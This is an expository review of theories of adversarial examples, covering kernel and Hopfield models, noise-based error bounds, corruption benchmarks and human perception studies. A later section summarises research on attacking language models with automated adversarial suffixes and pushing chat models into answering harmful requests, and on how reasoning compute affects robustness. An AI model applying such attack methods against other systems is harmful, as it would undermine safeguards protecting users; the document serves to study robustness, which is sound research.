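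Among existing laws, the neural feature ansatz has the most direct consequences for small input changes. It is a rule of thumb that theorists can only partly explain. Let W₁ be the matrix of first-layer weights and ∇f(x) the gradient of the output with respect to the input. According to the ansatz, training makes W₁ᵀW₁ roughly proportional to the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the data. The leading eigenvectors of W₁ᵀW₁ should therefore be the directions in which the output is most sensitive on average. Experimenters could compute these directions from the weights, move images along them, and check whether this causes more errors than random noise. But the ansatz doesn't predict how far an image must move to be misclassified, because the constant of proportionality is unknown. It also averages squared slopes, which have no sign, so the same movement may raise the score of one image and lower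 that of another.

Neural collapse helps locate the failure within the network. Late in training, the last hidden layer tends to map all images of a class to nearly the same point, and the points for different classes form a regular simplex, which keeps them as far apart in angle as possible. Because the classes are well separated in that layer, if a tiny perturbation still fools the network, the earlier layers must have magnified it enough to move the image toward another class's point.

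A law about the curvature of the loss limits the input gradient too, though very loosely. When gradient descent uses the whole training set and a learning rate η, the largest curvature with respect to the weights rises to about 2/η and stays there. In a fully connected network, the gradient with respect to the first-layer weights and the gradient with respect to the input share a factor, so a limit on one implies a limit on the other. If the network fits n training examples exactly under a squared loss, the slope at each training input xᵢ satisfies

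‖∇f(xᵢ)‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖ √(2n/η) / ‖xᵢ‖

where ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which the first layer magnifies its input. For 50,000 images of length 27.7 and a learning rate of 0.01, the right-hand side is about 114 times ‖W₁‖. With ‖W₁‖ = 1, a slope that steep would bring a score of 1 to zero within a distance of 0.009. The limit therefore permits extremely fragile networks, and is too loose to be useful.

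Similar internal representations might explain why perturbations transfer between networks. But researchers usually measure this similarity on ordinary inputs, and networks with similar representations of those inputs may still respond differently to perturbed ones. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that how similar the representations appear also depends on the measure used.

The theory of training settings could help experiments on vulnerability vary one factor at a time. Widening a network in the usual way also changes how much its internal features move during training. A scaling rule called the maximal update parameterisation keeps that movement about the same at every width, so experimenters could use it to test how width affects robustness without also changing how the network learns.

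Even a successful learning mechanics would explain only part of deep learning. Simon and colleagues compare it to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its behaviour to psychology. They accept that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. Whether an altered picture of a cat counts as an adversarial example depends on meaning, because a person must still see a cat in it. Learning mechanics might predict how far a picture is from the decision boundary, but not whether the picture just beyond the boundary still shows a cat. Coarse statistics also wouldn't reveal which algorithm a particular network has learned, which an auditor might need to know.

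The paper also predicts that the theory will fail in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. Adversarial images are handcrafted, but the networks they fool are large and ordinary, so a theory of ordinary networks should still cover these cases.

### Other general programmes

Statistical learning theory gives conditions under which a model that does well on its training data will also do well on new data from the same source. Its usual guarantees do not cover altered images, which come from a different source, so a classifier with a tilted boundary can satisfy such a guarantee and still be extremely fragile. Theorists can replace the ordinary loss with the robust loss, as the work on sample sizes did, but they then have to specify what the attacker may do. Zhao counts robustness among the topics that the three classical questions of approximation, optimisation and generalisation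 cannot fully cover.

The information-theoretic programme treats learning as compression, in which a network keeps the information that helps prediction and discards the rest. Information does not depend on scale, so a good network may keep faint patterns. In the earlier example with two normally distributed coordinates, the coordinate with the large difference between the classes gives the right label 84.1% of the time by itself, while the one with the small but regular difference does so 97.7% of the time. A network that can keep only one should therefore keep the second, although an attacker can reverse it with a change of 0.2. If that coordinate were multiplied by 100, it would carry the same information, but the attacker would need a change 100 times as large. To predict vulnerability, a theory of compression therefore also needs a measure of distance between inputs.

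Singular learning theory, which builds on Sumio Watanabe's work, studies the shape of the loss as a function of the weights. Its proponents hope to describe training as a series of phase transitions. The weights can change in some directions without changing the loss, and these changes can greatly affect robustness. For example, enlarging the weights attached to the black corner pixels of MNIST digits makes the network easier to fool but does not change its loss. Something other than the loss, such as the starting weights, must therefore determine whether the network is robust or fragile.

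Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, produced the superposition account. Simon and colleagues list sparsity among the field's assumptions, meaning that each feature matters for only a small fraction of inputs. This assumption may fail for attacked images even if it holds for ordinary ones. PGD attacks nearly tripled the number of active autoencoder features in the last group of layers of ResNet18. Interpretations checked only on ordinary inputs may therefore be wrong about a network under attack.

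### Can a theory of averages explain a worst-case failure?

Learning mechanics aims to predict what typically happens, and gives up guarantees about the worst case. Classical bounds give such guarantees, since they have to hold for every dataset that satisfies their assumptions, however unusual. Adversarial examples are worst cases in a different sense, so the theory could still cover them. An attacker looks for the worst perturbation of an image, but the image itself can be typical. Robust risk is the average, over all images, of the highest loss the attacker can cause, so it can have a typical value for a theory to predict.

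In the Gaussian task from the work on sample sizes, that value has an exact formula. Each input is the label times a vector θ, plus noise of size σ per coordinate, and the classifier uses the sign of w · x. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can lower the score in favour of the right label by exactly ε‖w‖. Accuracy under attack is therefore

Φ((c‖θ‖ − ε) / σ)

where c is the cosine of the angle between w and θ, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. Training affects the result only through c. For the learner that averages n examples, c is typically 1/√(1 + σ²/n). With 3,072 inputs and σ = 4.8 as before, one example gives a cosine of about 0.20. The accuracy is then 99.1% without an attack and 61% under an attack with an L2 budget of 10. Four examples raise the cosine to 0.38 and the accuracy under attack to 99.1%. The cosine varies between training sets, by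 about 8% when there is one example, but this relative variation shrinks as the dimension grows.

*Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (Thériault, 2025) notes that physicists have used statistical mechanics to study attacks on linear models. Deep networks are harder to analyze because the worst perturbation has no exact formula. If the perturbation budget ε is small enough for the network to be nearly linear, an attack succeeds when an image's margin is smaller than ε times the length of the margin's input gradient. A theory that predicted how margin and gradient length vary together across images would therefore also predict robust accuracy at small budgets. Robust accuracy is the kind of coarse statistic that learning mechanics is meant to predict, though it would not show which images are easiest to attack.

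### When ordinary training is robust, and when it overfits

In very wide networks with the usual scaling, each weight barely changes during training, but together these small changes alter the output a lot. Theorists call this lazy training. The output then depends almost linearly on the weights, and the trained network predicts by comparing a new input with every training input, using a fixed measure of similarity called the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

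Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, worked out the robust risk of such networks when they predict a number instead of a class. The attacker may move the input by a distance r, and the risk is the average of the largest squared gap between the prediction there and the true value at the original input. For an unknown function of d inputs with smoothness s, learned from n noisy examples, the lowest risk that any method can guarantee is on the order of

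r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d)).

The first term is the error the attack adds, and the second is the ordinary error of learning from limited data. With one input, s = 1 and 1,000 examples, the sum is r² + 0.01, ignoring constants. Attacks shorter than about 0.1 therefore add little to the error.

Hou and colleagues proved that wide networks reach this rate without adversarial training if s is above d/2 and training stops at the right time (about 100 in this example). Early stopping helps because training fits some patterns in the labels faster than others. After time t, the network has fitted a share 1 − e^(−λt) of a pattern with eigenvalue λ, and jagged patterns tend to have small eigenvalues. Suppose two equally strong patterns have eigenvalues of 1 and 0.001. At time 10, the network has fitted nearly all of the first and 1% of the second. Each pattern adds (1 − e^(−λt))²/λ to the squared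 norm of the learned function, a measure of its roughness. The second pattern adds a tenth as much as the first at time 10, but 1,000 times as much once training is complete. Label noise contains many jagged patterns, so a network has to become very rough to fit all of it.

If training continues until the network fits every noisy label exactly, the robust risk is at least a constant times log(nr^d), provided that nr^d grows without limit as data are added. Here nr^d is roughly the number of training inputs within the attacker's reach. A function that fits every label passes through all of these noisy values, and the attacker can choose the worst. The logarithm appears because the largest of k normal errors with standard deviation σ has a square of roughly 2σ² ln k. This argument uses only the exact fit, so it applies to any method that fits every noisy label, including a network that learns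 features.

The ordinary risk can show no sign of this problem. Hou and colleagues also studied a kernel with an added narrow spike. Other researchers had proved that with this kernel, the ordinary error vanishes as data are added, even when the model fits noisy labels perfectly. With 100 examples on an interval of length 1, each spike is about two millionths wide, so the spikes together cover about 0.02% of the interval and a random test input almost never lands on one. But an attacker who can move the input by 0.02 has about four spikes within reach, and the robust risk again grows without limit.

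In the experiments, robust risk first fell and then rose during training on all three datasets, which had one, five and ten inputs. It rose drastically only with one input and levelled off in the other two cases. The robust risk of a finite network with 100,000 hidden units, trained on ten noisy points, followed the same U-shaped curve. The network's final function had sharp peaks at the training points.

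This mechanism is unlikely to explain why photograph classifiers fail. At an L2 budget of 0.5, nr^d for CIFAR-10 is about 10⁻⁹²⁰, and every training image of another class is much farther away than 0.5. Narrow spikes would also be isolated and hard to find by following gradients, whereas attacks on image classifiers easily find errors this way, in dozens of independent directions. The theorems also assume that the input dimension stays fixed as the number of examples grows. Overfitting to noisy labels may still add to vulnerability, as it did in Nakkiran's task with black and white images.

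### Replacing the attack with a formula

Kernel methods can also make adversarial training easier to analyse. A kernel method represents each input x by a list of features φ(x), possibly infinitely long, and its prediction is linear in those features. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the attacker change the features instead of the input. If the change has length at most δ, the worst squared error for a prediction f(x) of y is exactly

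(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)²

where ‖f‖ is the norm of the function, the same kind of quantity that early stopping keeps small. No search is necessary, and the robust risk becomes an ordinary average of this expression.

The formula also gives an upper bound on the damage from real input changes that move the features by no more than δ. For the kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²), inputs 0.1 apart have features 0.14 apart. If a function has a norm of 2 and an error of 0.2 at some input, its squared error there is 0.04, and no input change of up to 0.1 can raise it above about 0.23. The true worst case may be much lower, because most changes to the features do not correspond to any input, and because the formula uses the same norm everywhere, even where the function is flat. Applying the method to a deep network would be harder, because its features usually change during training.

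### An associative memory under attack

Thériault solved a model that is less like an image classifier but has an exact threshold for an attack. The model is a Hopfield network, which starts from a damaged pattern of N entries, each 1 or −1, and changes the entries to lower a quantity called the energy until it settles. The network has stored many examples of a hidden pattern, each so noisy that it barely resembles that pattern, and it should settle on the hidden pattern itself.

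The attacker takes the hidden pattern and replaces a share ε of its entries with those of one stored example. The network is "dense", meaning that each term of its energy multiplies p entries together, where the original Hopfield network multiplies two. The pull toward the hidden pattern is then proportional to ηα(1 − ε)^(p−1), where α is the number of examples on a suitable scale and η depends on how noisy they are. The pull toward the single example is proportional to ε^(p−1). The network recovers the hidden pattern if the first pull is stronger, so the attack fails below

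ε* = (ηα)^(1/(p−1)) / (1 + (ηα)^(1/(p−1))).

With p = 4, the threshold is ½ when ηα is 1 and ⅔ when ηα is 8. In simulations with 1,024 entries, the threshold agreed well with the formula when the attacker used a typical example. Random replacements are much less effective, because a random pattern typically overlaps with any one example by only about 1/√N, or 1/32 for N = 1,024.

The model thus reproduces the gap between adversarial and random changes, and robustness increases with the number of stored examples. Thériault compares these examples to the weights of an ordinary network and suggests that larger networks may be more robust for a similar reason. But the perturbations are large. At a threshold of ½, the attacker reverses about a quarter of all entries, since half of the replaced entries already have the right value by chance. The attack mixes in only one example, so a different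 attack might succeed with fewer changes. The formula is therefore exact for this attack but gives only an upper bound on robustness against all attacks.

### Lazy and rich training

The kernel results assume lazy training, but most networks that classify photographs learn new internal features, which theorists call rich training. A very wide network trains lazily when its output is divided by the square root of its width. Dividing by the width itself forces the weights to move further and makes the training rich. Shrinking the output has the same effect in small networks. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions used by the smaller network. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss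 still fell.

In lazy training, first-layer weights stay close to their random starting values, but whether the vulnerability of random networks survives training depends on how the network is initialized. Hou and colleagues use a network with two identical halves whose outputs cancel, so before training it outputs zero for every input and perturbations have no effect. In the infinite-width limit, the trained network's output depends only on the input's length and its inner products with the training inputs. A short step perpendicular to the input and to all the training inputs barely changes these quantities, so it barely changes the output.

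A lazy network without cancelling halves keeps its random initial function and adds what it learns to it, so the random slopes in unused directions survive training. Training networks with and without cancelling halves on the same data and comparing their robustness would measure how much vulnerability comes from these slopes.

Rich training removes some of this randomness but does not guarantee robustness. In the cluster tasks, where the units moved toward patterns in the data, training produced fragile networks with ordinary ReLUs and robust networks with suitable polynomial ReLUs. Lazy networks can also be robust or fragile, depending on when training stops, so the regime alone does not determine how vulnerable a network is.

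A fair comparison would use the same architecture and the same photographs, vary only the output multiplier, and stop each training run at the same accuracy on unaltered images. If the distance to the nearest error hardly changed, kernel theories might explain more about ordinary networks than their assumptions suggest. If it changed a lot, an explanation would have to include how features form, which Hou and colleagues leave to future work.

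## Does one explanation also cover noise, language models and people?

Most of the theories so far concern one failure, in which an attacker fools an image classifier by changing a photograph by less than a fixed distance. But image classifiers also make mistakes on pictures with random noise, language models make mistakes when someone adds a few words to a text, and people sometimes misjudge altered pictures. A theory that also predicted these failures would have much better support than one fitted to photographs alone.

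### From errors in noise to nearby errors

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples are about as close as we should expect, given how often networks fail on noisy pictures. Suppose that the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at an L2 distance d. Someone makes many copies of the image and adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every input number. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry a copy across it. That part is a single normal number with standard deviation σ, however many inputs there are. If a share μ of the copies end up on the wrong side, then

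d = σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is again the value that a standard normal number exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of 1% it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the boundary is 0.23 away. The noise itself has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54, for a CIFAR-10 picture. An attacker can therefore cause an error with a change 24 times shorter than the noise.

The conversion also shows that a test with noise can reveal little about adversarial vulnerability. If the nearest error is at a distance of 0.4 from an image, it is well within the usual L2 attack budget of 0.5, but only about 3 in 100,000 noisy copies of the image would be misclassified.

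Real decision boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts.

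For most images, attacks did not find errors much closer than the error rate under random noise suggests. This is evidence against the theory that errors come from narrow spikes around memorised examples, as in the kernel models that fit noisy labels exactly. Random noise would almost never hit such spikes, but attacks would still find them close by. One picture of a panda may be an exception. At σ = 0.08, the ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of its noisy copies "miniature poodle", which puts an error about 0.25 away, and an attack aimed at that label succeeded at 0.19. But an attack that accepted any wrong label succeeded at 0.024. If the boundary were flat and that close, about 38% of the noisy copies would have been wrong.

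For images that are already noisy, a theorem limits the distance to the nearest error without assuming that the boundary is flat. If any classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were close to this limit, so they could become more robust on noisy images only by making fewer errors on them. The theorem also applies to people, but they may make so few errors at a given noise level that their limit is much larger.

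The argument relates two measurements without explaining either. A network could fail under both noise and attack because of its training, its data or its internal representations, and the formula would hold in each case as long as the boundary was nearly flat.

### Fog, contrast and compressed files

If noise and attacks expose the same weakness, training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures with many kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. These are some of the accuracies, averaged over the levels:

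| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise, σ up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% | 91.1% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Reduced contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Average of all corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Both methods improved accuracy under noise and some kinds of blur, but reduced it in fog and at low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. One possible reason is that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small differences in brightness. Fog and low contrast shrink the difference in brightness between an object and its background, so the network may fail to detect the object.

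Another exception is the adversarially trained handwritten-digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which resists L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. Under noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, it classified only 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It appears to round each pixel to black or white, which undoes any change of up to 0.3, but the noise changes about 37 of the 784 pixels by enough to flip them. A network can therefore be robust within a norm bound because of a method that fails outside that bound.

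Small changes can also cause errors without an attacker or random noise. An ImageNet network trained on noise correctly classified 57% of very noisy photographs, but only 10% of the same photographs after JPEG compression, although the two versions are hard to tell apart by eye. Compression isn't random or aimed at the network, so the noise formula and a theory of worst-case directions both fail to predict how much it reduces accuracy.

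### Language models and added text

Text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. An attacker has to add or replace whole tokens and can't make a change as gradual as slightly brightening an image, so the limit on an attack is a number of tokens instead of a distance. Stevinson and colleagues note that the language model Llama 3 8B has more than 128,000 tokens, so an attacker who may add ten has about 10⁵¹ strings to choose from.

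*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured how the success of such attacks depends on model size. The researchers trained models from two families, Pythia (8 million to 12 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion), to classify texts. They then used automated searches to find a short string that changed the model's answer when added to the end of a text. In two of the six tasks, the added string could not change the right answer. In the other four, the researchers checked a sample by hand to see whether it had.

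Larger models were often, but not always, harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to tell whether the first word of a text was longer than the second, larger models were no harder to fool. Accuracy on unaltered texts does not explain the pattern, since even the smallest Pythia model classified 98% of the spam test correctly.

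With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given robustness. At every size that Howe and colleagues studied, doubling both the attacker's and the defender's computation favoured the attacker. This advantage shrank as models grew, so it might reverse for very large ones. Larger Qwen2.5 chat models, which have had safety training, were also steadily harder to push into answering harmful requests. The researchers attribute this to this safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently, and not to size alone.

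These results weaken the case that vulnerability comes from a shortage of ordinary training data. Attacks worked on both Qwen2.5, which was trained on 18 trillion tokens, and Pythia, which was trained on about 300 billion. The results fit the law of robustness better, because it rules out smoothness in small models without guaranteeing it in large ones. The superposition account gives no clear prediction, because a larger model has more dimensions, which reduces interference, but may also store more features, which increases it.

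A language model's answer can also change when somebody rewords or reformats a question without meaning to attack it. These changes are closer to noise, and the argument from noise has a simple counterpart for text, in which the number of attempts replaces distance. If 1% of the harmless rewordings of a question make a model answer wrongly, an attacker who tries 300 of them at random will find an error with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. We don't need a theory of high-dimensional geometry to explain that success, but we would still need to explain why 1% of the rewordings fail.

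### More computation for each answer

Nearly all the theories treat a network as a fixed function from input to answer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the number of steps can vary. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, with increasing amounts of computation per answer and no adversarial training for the tasks. In many cases the share of successful attacks fell toward zero as computation grew, though there were important exceptions.

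In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that more inference-time computation also made smaller open models more robust, but only while the intermediate steps were hidden from attackers. When the steps were accessible, more computation consistently made the models less robust. A longer chain of steps probably offers more places for something to go wrong.

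*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. Models that are already robust would then gain the most, because for them attacked inputs are closer to the training data. In tests with image attacks, less robust models also began to benefit once the researchers reduced the attack budget. If this is right, reasoning adds to whatever robustness a network has and cannot replace it. A theory of fixed functions might still explain the network's initial interpretation of an image, but it would also have to explain how later steps correct that interpretation.

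### Can the same perturbations influence people?

People correctly identify many altered images that networks misclassify. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested photographs half hidden by geometric patterns, and even the best models misclassified about 13% of those that people identified correctly. Adversarial perturbations may still affect people slightly, and several experiments have looked for such effects.

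In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) added a layer to ten networks that blurs pictures roughly as the eye does, then made perturbations that fooled all ten at once. The L-infinity limit was 32/255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet, so the changes were visible. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, then saw flashing patterns, and then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

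Any visible disturbance might lower accuracy, so the researchers also added each perturbation upside down. The inverted perturbations changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers given by two test networks. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate with the adversarial perturbation than with the inverted one. The same was true of 16 out of 24 people for spiders and snakes, and 23 out of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as cat or dog for an altered aeroplane. They chose the perturbation's target label more often than chance.

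Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, and probably the same data. They found that people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial perturbation than with the inverted one. When people had unlimited time, they found a smaller increase in errors for cats and dogs, from 8.9% to 13.5%. They acknowledge that the perturbations may have partly hidden important details.

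Their main experiments avoided this problem with much smaller changes, between 2/255 and 16/255, and no time limit. In one of them, the researchers assigned each of 389 people to one of four pairs of classes. The 98 people assigned to cat and truck saw two versions of the same picture, which showed neither a cat nor a truck, with one version perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". In some blocks of trials they had to choose the more cat-like version, and in others the more truck-like one. A general preference for the less distorted picture could not produce the right choice in both kinds of block.

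At a perturbation budget of 2/255, people chose the version that the perturbation favoured on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. If we assume that people and the network guessed whenever they didn't follow the perturbation, people followed it on about 4% of trials and the network on about 71%. The effect on people was reliable but tiny, and it grew with the budget.

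Neither version showed the named object, so these choices were not mistakes. When people classified the altered pictures instead, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255. The experiment therefore shows that people respond slightly to the same patterns, but it does not show that they have adversarial examples at these budgets.

Earlier studies of more obviously artificial images conflicted. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reported that people could reliably predict the labels machines would give, even for pictures resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that agreement between people and machines was weak and fell to near chance after controls for the choice of images and labels. People could often guess from colour or another superficial cue. The image pairs used by Veerabadran's group are a better test because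 both versions start from the same picture.

### Larger changes, designed with robust networks

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports far larger effects from perturbations designed with adversarially trained networks. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. With an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal. When the perturbation aimed at a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations with the same L2 norm designed with a standard network had almost no effect.

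A perturbation budget of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet pictures, and people tolerate random noise of length 30. But this budget is ten times the one used to train the most effective network, and amounts to about 20/255 per input value. Changes also had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted a second robust network.

Gaziv and colleagues describe these perturbations as shortcuts between human perceptions, and count an answer as wrong if it differs from the original label. But if most people see a bird in an altered picture of a dog, the right answer may have changed. Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference, which supports the idea that it did. If so, many of the altered pictures would not be adversarial examples as the term is defined for classifiers.

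Robust networks still draw the boundaries between categories differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports a test using 1,008 pictures made with an image generator, each of which made two robust networks confidently choose different labels. Sixty people chose between the same two labels. The four networks tested matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of other people matched them at least 85% of the time.

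The average of the four network figures has to be 50%, because whenever one network in a pair agrees with a person, the other disagrees. The result does show that none of the four was closer to people than its rivals. In a comparison without this constraint, 17 other robust networks agreed with individual people on 67.3% of choices, while people agreed with each other on 81.3%. Among those 17, networks with higher robust accuracy did not tend to agree with people more.

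### Neurons under attack

People may be stable even though their individual neurons are not. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, attacked neurons in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that helps to recognise objects. Nobody can compute the gradient of a living neuron, so they trained a network to predict the responses at 21 recording sites and used it to design perturbations. They showed the monkey the altered pictures, retrained the network on the new responses, and repeated this over six days.

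To compare neurons with artificial units, the researchers divided each change in response by the normal variation of that site or unit across pictures. The monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of a standard ResNet50, but slightly more sensitive than those of adversarially trained networks. The attacks relied on an imperfect model, so the neurons may be more sensitive than measured. On average, an L2 change of about 4 to a picture from a site's least preferred category made the site respond as strongly as it did to a picture from its favourite.

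An attack on one neural site does not necessarily change what the animal sees, because recognition depends on many neurons and the attack may leave the others nearly unchanged. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) reports that subtle perturbations can also push a whole group of such neurons toward a chosen pattern of activity. The size of this change in activity does not by itself establish how much recognition changes.

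Two papers from 2026 suggest why human vision might be more stable. *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* proposes that people recognise objects from a narrow range of spatial frequencies, which loses useful information but increases resistance to noise. Most convolutional networks use a broader range. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* reports that networks trained to match activity in the human visual cortex became more robust, with larger gains when the activity came from later stages of processing. Going by the paper's title, these gains are separate from the choice of frequencies, so a narrow range may not be the main reason for human stability.

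### Should one cause explain them all?

The account based on data features explains the human results most easily. If perturbations contain real patterns of the target class, people who are weakly sensitive to those patterns should lean toward that class, as they did. Robust networks rely more on large, visible patterns, so perturbations designed with these networks should affect people more, and they do. The account needs an extra assumption to explain why people give the faint patterns so little weight. Random weights cannot explain why people lean toward the target class, since a perturbation built from one network's random weights would be meaningless to a person.

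The linear explanation accounts for noise best, because it predicts the distance to an error from the error rate. It does not cover fog, and it applies to language models only with adjustments, because an attacker cannot change a token by an arbitrarily small amount. Superposition could exist in image classifiers, language models and brains, but nobody has measured it in a way that predicts how robust each one is.

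*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* treats vulnerability as a mismatch between machines and people, because the images that a network confidently classifies as cats are far more varied than the natural photographs that people call cats. But people also recognise cats in drawings, silhouettes and noisy photographs, so the dimension of natural photographs, about 20, underestimates the dimension of the set that people accept.

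There is no strong reason to expect a single cause. The term "adversarial example" groups failures by their result, an error after a small change, and different mechanisms can produce that result. Attacks on photographs and on text clearly share one feature, a search for the worst-case input to a model that learned to do well on average. This explains why searching helps the attacker, but not how large a change the attacker needs.

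An experiment with people could separate some of the mechanisms. Nakkiran's perturbations fool one network but hardly any other, while ordinary PGD perturbations often transfer between networks. If shared data features cause people to lean toward the target class, they should do so with the perturbations that transfer but not with Nakkiran's, under the same size limit.
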